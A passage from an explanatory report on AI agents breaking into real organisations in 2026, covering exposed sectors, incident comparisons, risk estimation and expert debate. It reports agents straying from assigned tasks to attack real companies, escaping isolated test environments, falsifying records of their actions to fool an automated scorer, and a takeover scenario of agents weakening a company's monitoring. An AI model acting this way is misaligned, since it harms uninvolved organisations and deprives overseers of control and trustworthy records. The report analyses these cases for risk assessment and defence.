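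Faisal also uses "no human in the loop" for the Italian case, in which one agent coordinated five others. No person had to pass instructions between the six agents, but someone presumably gave the coordinating agent its goal.

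## Which organisations are exposed, and why

Agents have entered a water utility's office network, a company that hosts AI models, and a business that happened to share its name with a fictional one. Size and industry are not good guides to which organisations might be affected next, so it is more useful to group the victims by what let the agent in.

### Six kinds of exposed organisation

| Kind | Example | What lets an intruder in | What depends on it |
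|---|---|---|---|
| Small utilities with old equipment | Braham's water plant | Controllers reachable from the internet, some with default passwords | One community's water |
| Platforms that process strangers' files | Hugging Face | Software that must handle whatever people upload | Models, datasets and code that others use |
| Software registries and automatic installers | PyPI | Anyone can publish, and machines install without asking a person | Every program that uses the package |
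| Governments and their suppliers | Taiwan's agencies | Public websites, weak passwords, idle systems | Personal records and public services |
| AI developers and testing firms | OpenAI's research network | Capable agents already run inside | Unreleased models, and outsiders the agents can reach |
| Bystanders | The company with the unlucky name | An agent mistakes them for a target or finds them useful | Anything |

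The table includes Braham because it had old devices and few people to look after them. No public evidence links AI to the attack there. Small hospitals belong in the same row because they have the same weaknesses.

Platforms have more difficulty reducing their exposure than utilities do. A water company can disconnect its controllers from the internet and still supply water, though staff may have to drive out to the pumps. Hugging Face's business depends on accepting files from strangers, so it has to limit what those files can do once uploaded.

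Package registries are exposed because other machines trust the packages they host. Mythos 5's package reached only 15 machines before PyPI removed it, probably because only security companies had a reason to install an unknown package. A harmful change to a popular package could have spread much further in the same time.

Governments have to keep many systems open to the public, and even a small office can be valuable to attackers solely for its connections. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that hackers have long used state and local bodies as gateways to other targets. Hackers can use a supplier with access to several agencies in the same way.

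Bystanders are the hardest group to predict, and there may be many of them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during tests (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). Transluce, a research group, and the security company Corridor found further cases, including some on US and Canadian government websites. One agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws as another way to get the records.

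These cases vary widely in severity. Corridor's co-founder Jack Cable called the hacks "quite rudimentary", and in many cases agents accessed databases and websites that were already open to the public. The number of notified organisations is therefore a poor estimate of how many suffered a break-in.

### What agents exploit better than people do

Five conditions recur across the six groups: systems that outsiders can reach, weak or leaked passwords, services that trust one another, too few staff, and slow detection. Agents make some of these much more dangerous but barely worsen others.

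AI agents add little to attackers' ability to find reachable systems, because ordinary search services already list internet-connected equipment. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that the attackers interested in Siemens controllers used such services. An agent also cannot remotely enter a machine that has no connection to anything.

Agents are better suited than people to exploiting leaked passwords. A person could have found the Hugging Face credentials that one agent found in a public dataset, but few people would read through a dataset in case it contained a password. A leaked credential is more useful when services trust each other, because it can open several of them. Mythos 5 used one leaked credential to get into a company's live database. When a password opens an unfamiliar service, an agent can read the instructions in seconds.

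Persistence is an agent's clearest advantage, as the many failed actions against Hugging Face showed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. However, this assumes that the system has a flaw that the agent can use. If it has none, every attempt will fail, as the agent in the Zhuhai operator's log found when it met a login requirement.

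An intruder's speed matters most when nobody is monitoring the system. If a utility's only technician works 40 hours a week, an intrusion that starts at a random time has a 76% chance of starting while he is away. This was also true of human intruders, who could choose to work at night. But a person who needed several days would eventually overlap with the technician's shift, whereas an agent might finish before he returned.

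Michael Morgenstern of the consultancy DayBlink told Sabin that none of these attacks is new, but "now a single person with AI can run them at scale". The familiar defences therefore still work: closing unneeded services, replacing leaked passwords, fixing known flaws and limiting what each account can do. They matter more now, because intruders are more likely to check whether an organisation has neglected them.

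### Why being an unattractive target protects less than it did

A parish council used to be protected because hardly anyone would bother to attack it. Skilled intruders have limited time and must choose their targets. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would take such a person 20 hours. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year could attempt 100 similar networks. Given a list of 10,000 organisations, they would pick the 100 that looked most rewarding and never reach the other 9,900, even if many of those were just as easy to enter.

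An agent makes poorer victims worth attacking, even if it is much worse at breaking in than the expert. A long attempt at the same range cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. If the expert's time is worth $50 an hour, his attempt costs $1,000. Suppose he succeeds half the time and the agent succeeds one time in ten. He then breaks even on victims worth $2,000 each, while the agent's operator breaks even at $460.

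At $46 each, full attempts on all 10,000 organisations would still cost $460,000. But an agent can abandon most targets early, as the one in the Zhuhai log did. That agent had also chosen a product partly by how many organisations used it. To an attacker who works this way, what a council does matters less than which software it runs.

AI agents increase the risk to unattractive targets whose weaknesses take some adapting to exploit, such as an unusual configuration or a password that works only on a second system. Exploiting these weaknesses used to require a person's attention. Being an unattractive target already gave little protection against simple flaws that are identical across machines, because self-spreading programs and automatic scripts have long tried those flaws on every machine they could reach, including those of councils few people had heard of.

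The attacker still needs time after a break-in to work out what the stolen data is worth, and to sell it or negotiate a ransom. If an operator can handle only 50 victims a year, he will still choose the richest, even if he can break into 5,000 organisations. Being an unattractive target therefore still gives some protection against extortion. It gives less protection against the break-in itself, after which the council would still have to find out what the intruder did and rebuild its machines. Models can also do some of the attacker's later work. In the Mexican campaign, GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up.

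In cases of unintended access, the victim's wealth did not matter. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked was a target because of its name. Nobody had weighed the likely profit against the cost, so having little worth stealing would not have protected it.

### Likelihood of entry and consequence of entry

A small water system and a large software platform differ in how easy they are to break into and in how much depends on them. The water system may have one technician and a default password, so a break-in is likely to succeed. The platform has security staff and tools that search its logs for intruders, so breaking in should take more skill, though a large group of agents managed it at Hugging Face.

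The potential consequences, however, were greater at Hugging Face than at Braham. The failure at Braham affected one small town for a couple of hours, whereas an intruder at Hugging Face who wanted to do harm could have tried to tamper with files that many other companies rely on.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 small utilities serve 4,000 people each, and each has a 5% chance of a disruptive break-in every year. On average, 50 break-ins a year would affect 200,000 people. Now suppose a platform with 20 million users has a 1% chance of one each year. The expected number of people affected is also 200,000 a year, but in nearly every year no one would be affected, and about once a century all 20 million would be.

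The two risks call for different preparation even though the averages match. A town that loses its pumps can borrow water or staff from its neighbours, but when a platform fails, its customers may all need help on the same day. The averages also give equal weight to a day without water and a leaked password, although the harms are not equal.

Utilities could also fail together if they share a flaw, and neighbouring towns would then have no spare staff to lend. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), several former officials and security experts pointed to water and electricity when asked about their worst fears. Many utilities failing at once might justify such a fear, though the failure of a single small one hardly would.

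Attackers are likely to get into rural hospitals, and the consequences are serious when they do. These hospitals have limited resources, and most are more than 35 miles from another hospital, according to the White House (2024), so it is hard to send patients elsewhere when the computers fail. Hospitals, like water plants, need extra staff to work by hand, but unlike water plants, they cannot ask people to use less of their service until the system is restored.

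### Official figures on water and health

Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. They serve 31 million people, an average of about 4,200 per water system. Big cities account for much of that population, so the typical system must serve fewer people than the average and has fewer bills from which to pay for security.

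The US water sector's cybersecurity task force says in *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) that old control systems are incompatible with modern security methods, and that smaller utilities often lack the capital to replace them. Security also competes for attention with other duties, such as meeting regulatory requirements. A manager who must meet a legal water-quality standard this year has a sensible reason to put off replacing a controller that still works. According to *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also warned that "far too many" utilities have outdated software, poor password practices and control systems open to the internet.

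Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic security measures but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

Health care organisations reported a record 804 large data breaches to the US health department in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, according to *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026). Starks adds that the FBI named the sector the top target for ransomware that year. The breaches affected about 174,000 people each on average, far more than a rural hospital treats, so large organisations must account for much of the total. The figures cover stolen records, so they reveal little about how often attacks interrupted treatment, and they don't show which attackers used AI. But they are good evidence that health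 organisations were already easy to breach before agents became common.

### Help for operators since August 2026

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter, reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), calls for "collective action". Some signatories sell the models that attackers use, some sell defences, and some sell both.

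Four days later the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that it had planned for months before the July attacks. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that thirteen companies provide free services to water utilities, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners. Participating utilities receive assessments and hands-on help with repairs. The companies would have to cover about 285 public water systems a week to reach all of those in Texas within six months, so the pilot can only be a trial. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, says its lessons will guide any expansion.

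A second pilot, Project Lifeline 250, began in South Carolina on 26 October for rural hospitals. It includes replacing old, high-risk devices and supplying backup equipment so that a hospital can keep treating patients after an attack. This is the more promising part because it reduces both the chance that attackers get in and the harm they do if they succeed. Starks notes that the White House has not said what will happen when the six months end. If no one maintains the new devices, a hospital will slowly become as exposed as it was before.

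AI companies have mostly offered access to their models. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), and aims for defenders to use it within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security teams. OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information among thousands of public organisations. The company has not disclosed the size of the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

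The billion is largely a discount on OpenAI's own products, which a utility cannot spend on staff. After the July water attacks, the company had offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. If that $1 million in credits was the total, and the more than 100 systems on CISA's list had split it equally, each would have received less than $10,000.

In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, given as credits, for developers who repair open-source software and for infrastructure security (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October it added a programme that provides models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure, including Dragos, CrowdStrike and Rockwell Automation. This may suit small utilities better than direct access to the models, since a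 firm that knows their equipment can do the work. But *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it is unclear who will pay for the computing or how the companies will test repairs without disrupting service.

The same announcement included a free scanner for open-source projects. It sends its findings to the software's maintainers without a human checking them first, so some will be wrong. Anthropic's earlier work with selected defenders had shown that finding flaws is faster than verifying and repairing them. A volunteer who receives twenty new reports, five of them false, may know more about the software's flaws but be no safer until he has worked through them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes an assessment that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

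Earlier programmes also suggest that many organisations will not take up free help. By September 2024, about 350 of some 1,800 rural hospitals (19%) were using a free security programme arranged by the White House (Nextgov, *Under a quarter of rural hospitals*, 2024). Microsoft later counted more than 550 in its own programme, nearly a third of the total (Behncken and Burchfield, *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience*). That is progress, but hospitals that join still have to fix their security problems, and those with the fewest staff may be the least likely to apply.

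Nicole Tisdale, testifying to a congressional subcommittee, recommended funding "circuit riders", advisers who travel between small rural water systems. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) also recommends hands-on help for small systems, along with stronger defences for large ones. A bill in Congress would instead spend $100 million on a CISA pilot that gives infrastructure operators free access to advanced AI models (Starks, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, 2026). But CISA may struggle to take on more work. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that it lacked "the bench strength" even to advise policymakers on the changing threat (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

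For a utility without security staff, a travelling security adviser seems a better use of money than access to an advanced AI model. The adviser can change default passwords and disconnect controllers that don't need to be online, and neither job requires such a model. Model access is more useful to software makers and security firms, because their fixes can reach thousands of customers at once.

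### The Five Eyes guidance on agents inside critical infrastructure

An organisation can also expose itself by installing its own agent. Such an agent has legitimate passwords from the start, so it can reach systems that an outsider would have to break into. On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the five governments' first joint security guidance specifically about agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it contains more than 100 recommendations, with particular attention to critical infrastructure and defence.

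The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency, as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that they also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. For a water company, this could mean letting an agent draft maintenance reports from copied data but not access the accounts that control pumps.

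This is in tension with the offers of help that followed, since AI companies now encourage the same utilities to use models to improve their defences. The two are compatible if the agent examines a copy of the software and a person tests and installs the repair, but not if a short-staffed utility gives the agent access to live systems because nobody has time for the testing and installation.

The advice about access is stronger than the advice about tasks. An agent searching for century-old divorce records, a very low-risk task, began testing a website for flaws. A manager who judged the danger by the task would have approved it. Limits on what the agent could reach would have protected the website whatever the task was.

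## What an incident is evidence of: updating a risk estimate

What an assessor can infer from an incident depends on how it came about. If a criminal orders an agent to break into a company and the agent succeeds, the incident is evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they attack without being told to. A break-in during a safety test can be evidence of both, though under conditions that most agents never encounter.

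### The cases compared

| Case | Intended? | Safeguards | What people did | Who noticed, and after how long | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | On, but attackers lied to the model | 10–20% of the tactical work, including key approvals | Anthropic; delay unclear | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Yes | On (public products) | Ran the campaign | Gambit Security; one to two months | Data theft, but no access to the plant's controls |
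| Zhuhai session log, May 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Set the first task | Unit 42; within 12 weeks | None by the agent |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Chose the first targets (Dream); some manual operations (ministry) | Dream or the ministry; warnings began 16 days after the last known wave | A data leak |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Reduced | Ran the test | Hugging Face, about two days; OpenAI, nine days | Stolen credentials, code and five datasets; a costly rebuild |
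| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | No | Classifiers off | Ran the tests | Anthropic; about seven months for the earliest | User data read, an account deleted, a harmful package run on 15 systems |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | No | Classifiers off | Ran the tests | AISI; three days | Limited effects |
| Switzerland, November 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Three break-ins in ten attacks |

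OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the compromise at Hugging Face began, 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and 73 days after an agent first tried to break into the shared service on 8 May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the delay at "at least a week", which is true on all three counts but far short of the 73 days.

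The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence of capability. The agents found unknown flaws, combined them with leaked credentials and got into a company with its own security staff. This shows that agents can do at least this much, given a strong model, reduced safeguards and a lot of computing. Anthropic's incidents add little evidence of capability because, according to Anthropic, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. They are better evidence of exposure, because they show what an agent can get into when it strays onto the internet and tries whatever it finds. The Swiss and Taiwanese break-ins are also mainly evidence of exposure.

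Only the unintended cases provide much evidence about propensity, because in the others someone had ordered an attack. Monterrey is a partial exception, because Claude singled out the gateway to the plant's controls without being asked.

The hostile campaigns are better evidence of how much harm an intrusion can do, because the intruders had a use for what they took. The Hugging Face case is mainly evidence of cleanup costs. The Zhuhai agent did no harm, but its log is evidence of how exposed systems are, because a login requirement stopped the agent.

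### How far one incident should move an estimate

An assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. The assessor compares how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false.

Every number in this example is invented. An analyst at an insurance company thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, by which she means that agents will break into more than 1,000 organisations next year. Then she reads about an incident. She thinks it had a probability of 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. Her new estimate is:

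(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 67%

Her colleague starts from the same 20% and reads the same news. But he thinks any company running tens of thousands of hacking agents behind weak controls would probably have had such an incident eventually, whatever the risk to everyone else. He puts its probability at 0.6 even if the risk is low, so his estimate rises only to 25%.

| Probability of the incident if the risk is low | Estimate that the risk is high, after the incident |
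|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% |

In the last row, the incident was equally likely whether the risk was high or low, so it does not change the estimate, however alarming it was. The analyst and her colleague agree about the incident but disagree about how surprising it would be if the risk were low, and they would save time by arguing about that.

How much an incident should change a risk estimate also depends on the belief in question. Before July 2026, someone might have doubted that agents could break into a company with competent security staff. The Hugging Face case nearly settles that they can, because it would have been close to impossible otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that criminals will break into 1,000 organisations next year, because that also depends on how many criminals have such agents and what they want.

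More incidents move the estimate further only if they are partly independent. If the analyst learned of an unrelated second incident with the same probabilities, her estimate would rise from 67% to 94%. But Anthropic's four incidents all took place in environments that one partner had built. After the first, an assessor should have expected more from the same source even if the risk elsewhere was low. If, given the first incident, the second had a probability of 0.9 in a high-risk world and 0.6 in a low-risk one, the estimate would rise only from 67% to 75%.

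Under Bayes' rule, anyone who would raise an estimate after an incident must also lower it after a period without one. On the analyst's original numbers, a year with no incident would reduce her estimate from 20% to about 5%. This assumes she would have heard about any incident, but Claude entered real systems in January and April 2026 and nobody knew until the summer. Poor detection makes a quiet year weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't make a report less informative. If only one incident in ten became public, a quiet year would reduce her estimate only to 19%, while a report of an incident would still raise it to 67%.

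Earlier research by Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that complex autonomous operations were beyond the practical abilities of the models then generally available. The company's newer paper, *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, concludes that this is changing faster than many defenders expected. That is a reasonable update, but the July incident doesn't show that the earlier finding was wrong, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model and none had the usual safeguards.

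### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first search found that Claude had entered real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000. This is not a rate for released models, and it could be too high or too low as an estimate of one. Applying it to ten million user sessions would give about 430 break-ins, but that number would be unreliable for the same reason.

The tests ran without the classifiers that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic later checked whether its public safeguards would have stopped its first three incidents. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session. They also flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet, so they were detecting hacking in general rather than the moment a test became a real attack. A separate safeguard in Claude Code, which blocks individual dangerous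 actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks this may be because the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise. The public safeguards would probably have greatly lowered the rate of such incidents, but by an amount that depends on the model and the safeguard.

Four of the six runs hit the same company in repeats of one test, so the six runs are not independent events. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or 2.1 per 100,000. With so few incidents, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. If the three incidents were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000.

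The number of runs that had a live connection is also unknown. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude *could* have reached the internet, and a model in a sealed environment can't attack an outside system however badly it behaves. If only 1,000 of the runs had a live connection, the rate among those would be 600 per 100,000.

The runs in the four incidents also involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a rate per run is a poor guide to a ten-minute session. And the testers had told Claude to attack something, while few customers give it such instructions.

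The rate of 4.3 per 100,000 runs combines two numbers: how often a run gets into a dangerous situation, and how often the model then does the wrong thing. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's systems 69% of the time after finding them. If every model behaved like that, such situations would need to arise in only about 6 of every 100,000 runs to produce the observed rate. A model can therefore have a low overall rate even if it usually does the wrong thing in those situations. For released models, an assessor would need both numbers separately, since customers may create such situations more or less often than testers do.

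If Anthropic had found no break-ins in the 141,006 runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still have been about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If each run had an independent chance *p* of a break-in, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power 141,006, which falls to 5% at that rate. A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide three by the number of runs. The bound holds only if the runs were independent and the search found every case. If the search would have caught only half of them, the bound doubles to about 4.3 per 100,000.

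The search missed the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per *100 million*, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, even though the number of bad runs had gone up. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, not because Claude had become safer.

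After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. Since then, AISI has disclosed its incident, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. That is enough to establish a pattern among organisations that test agents, but not to estimate how often such incidents happen.

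### Where incidents would enter a quantitative model

Researchers have studied the cost of cyberattacks widely, especially for insurance, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds only a few publications that provide a basis for modelling risks from AI.

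One group has published a detailed attempt for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states, and two involve sabotage of infrastructure. The risk in each scenario is a product of four factors:

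annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps and assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. They first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, drawing on past incidents and expert review. Then they estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For one scenario, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale.

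Each factor's estimate is a range, so a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual damage instead of a single figure.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor explained most of the rise. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the human experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

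The numbers are also out of date. They depend on two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, on which the best reported scores were about 60% and 12.5%. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a model that could reliably do every task, and found it significantly higher. That estimate is probably closer to the present situation. But once every strong model solves a benchmark, we can no longer use it to tell which of them adds more risk.

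Incident data would help most with the quantities that divided the experts. National agencies could supply counts of attackers and attempts, but these must be actual numbers, not descriptions such as "numerous". Success rates are available but uncertain. Three of ten Swiss attacks resulted in break-ins, which suggests a rate of 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, without accounting for unreported failures.

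Failed attacks are useful evidence too, if investigators can tell which step failed. In Monterrey, Claude found the gateway but couldn't log in. A modeller could therefore raise the estimated chance that an intruder with AI recognises industrial equipment, without changing the estimated chance that the intruder gets into it.

Not all harm from attacks that involve AI is harm that AI added. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) handles this by subtracting a baseline for each attack route and adding up the differences:

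added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

In an example with invented numbers, each successful attack does $100,000 of damage. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them, causing $2 million of damage. With AI, they make 5,000 attempts and succeed in 3%, causing $15 million, so AI adds $13 million a year. The July attacks on American water systems would belong in the no-AI baseline, because no official finding links AI to them.

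In the paper's cyber model, AI can increase the number of attempts and, on some routes, the success rate, but harm per success stays fixed. Incidents could test that assumption. In the Mexican campaign, GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up, which might make each theft more damaging. At Hugging Face, the agents' scattered test code made the cleanup harder.

An incident can also show that a risk estimate is missing a scenario. Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because they considered them unrealistic, and their two infrastructure scenarios assume attackers at the second-highest of five levels of ability. The Monterrey attackers showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, yet they tried to get into one because Claude had found it for them. They failed, and they were not necessarily amateurs, but the estimate should now include a separate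 scenario for less skilled attackers.

A bigger gap is that all nine scenarios start with a human attacker, so changing their numbers could not have made them predict the Hugging Face break-in. A model of unintended access would need to replace the number of attackers with the number of agents running, and the number of attempts per attacker with the chance that an agent leaves its task to attack someone.

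### Assumptions that no longer hold

One case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but it can refute a claim that something never happens. Under the claim that agents never attack without an order, the Hugging Face break-in would have had a probability of zero. By Bayes' rule, the break-in therefore reduces the probability of that claim to zero, however plausible the claim seemed before. It does not rule out the claim that agents *rarely* attack without an order.

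| Assumption | What contradicted it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A sophisticated intrusion needs constant human direction | Hugging Face | People set the goals in the known hostile campaigns and approved key steps in some |
| A test is harmless if its targets are fictional | Anthropic's incidents | Sealed environments would have prevented them |
| An agent told to attack one target will keep to it | Anthropic's incidents | A clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in replays |
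| Assessors can rate weaknesses one at a time | Hugging Face | Removing one essential link can still stop an attack |
| Agents started separately will work separately | Hugging Face | Agents need some shared place to communicate |
| Whoever runs an agent will be the first to notice an attack | Hugging Face | AISI noticed its own incident within three days |

In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations proceed in a straight line, or that one human attacker's limited attention constrains them. A security team that closes one route may stop a human intruder for the day, but if the intruders are AI agents, others may already be trying different routes.

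Security teams rate weaknesses one at a time because few have time to examine every combination. A company with ten minor weaknesses can check each one and mark it "low", because an attacker could do little with any one of them alone. But those ten weaknesses form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. The agents in July combined leaked passwords, flaws in the software that processed files, and a stranger's unsecured application. Each might have looked minor to whoever was responsible for it, and no one was responsible for all three.

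The assumption that an agent will keep to its target also matters outside AI companies, because ordinary firms are starting to use agents to test their own defences. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that such an agent may attack a firm's suppliers without permission. He advises firms to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it.

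### A containment failure, a loss of control or a turning point

McKerchar regards the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as containment failures. He argues that agents use the same methods as human attackers, so "the controls that stop one stop the other." In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue" for the OpenAI agents. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says. Experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, also think that familiar security and policy measures can largely control the threat.

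The history of the incidents supports them. OpenAI had an alert in June but let the test continue, and Anthropic's incidents depended on an open connection. Both companies could have prevented what happened by disconnecting the network or stopping the test, without a breakthrough in AI safety.

A developer can disconnect a test more easily than a product. An agent that answers email or repairs a live website needs the connections that a sealed test removes. Even in a test, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment with no direct internet access, through the service that was supposed to make direct access unnecessary. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

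Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also disputes Woodward's description. He told Stokel-Walker that breaking into an outside firm was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task. McKerchar's title has a similar problem, because Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real. This doesn't undermine his practical advice, and he doesn't rely on containment alone. His earlier Sophos post, *When the attacker is an AI agent*, treats model alignment as a core security concern.

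In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) sees the attack as a warning about loss of control. As one of the three outside investigators, she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers. Instead, she found large teams of agents that were all meant to be isolated.

Cotra argues from the direction of change. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, agents ran joint research projects that outlasted any single agent, and they worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models, and gradually take control of the company as it handed more of its work to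 AI. She says the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the earlier cases.

She also points out that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Agents that did try to fool people might leave much less evidence, so the next warning may not be as clear.

The best reply is that the agents were only pursuing a good score. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge says in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the model "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He is more worried about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another. He also said in July that there was no sign of an attempt to mislead users. Investigators found the falsified records later, but those were aimed at the scorer rather than at users. Nolan adds that OpenAI could still identify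 the model and control access to it, which it could not do if the model had copied itself elsewhere.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's scenario doesn't require agents with a goal of their own. A hidden presence inside the company would help any agent that aggressively pursued a high score. The trend is easier to question, because Cotra compares one extraordinary incident with a typical earlier one and doesn't define a scale for "50% of the way". Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent leading models show "far higher rates of misalignment" than earlier ones. But in Anthropic's re-enactments, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary tasks in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

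One part of Cotra's argument will soon be testable. At the end of August she predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden presence within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She was predicting what agents will be able to do, so she could be right even if no agent tries it.

Former intelligence officials have focused on attack capability. Rob Joyce, once the NSA's director of cybersecurity, called the Hugging Face breach the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm of 1988 (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). His reason was that agents can now find and exploit software flaws (Jamison, *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). Toner (2026) also calls the breach a turning point, as the first cyberattack that AI "conceived, designed, and executed".

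Toner wrote this on 28 July, two days before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked real companies as early as April. Other organisations had therefore been attacked before Hugging Face by agents that nobody had directed at them, but Hugging Face was the first known victim of hundreds of agents working together.

However, the case for a turning point doesn't depend on who was first. Recorded Future argues that once somebody has shown that agents can complete such an operation, what matters is how soon others can afford to repeat it. Open-weight models have recently trailed leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to the July models, anyone could download a comparable model between November 2026 and February 2027. It would probably take longer, because the main July model was stronger than those on sale.

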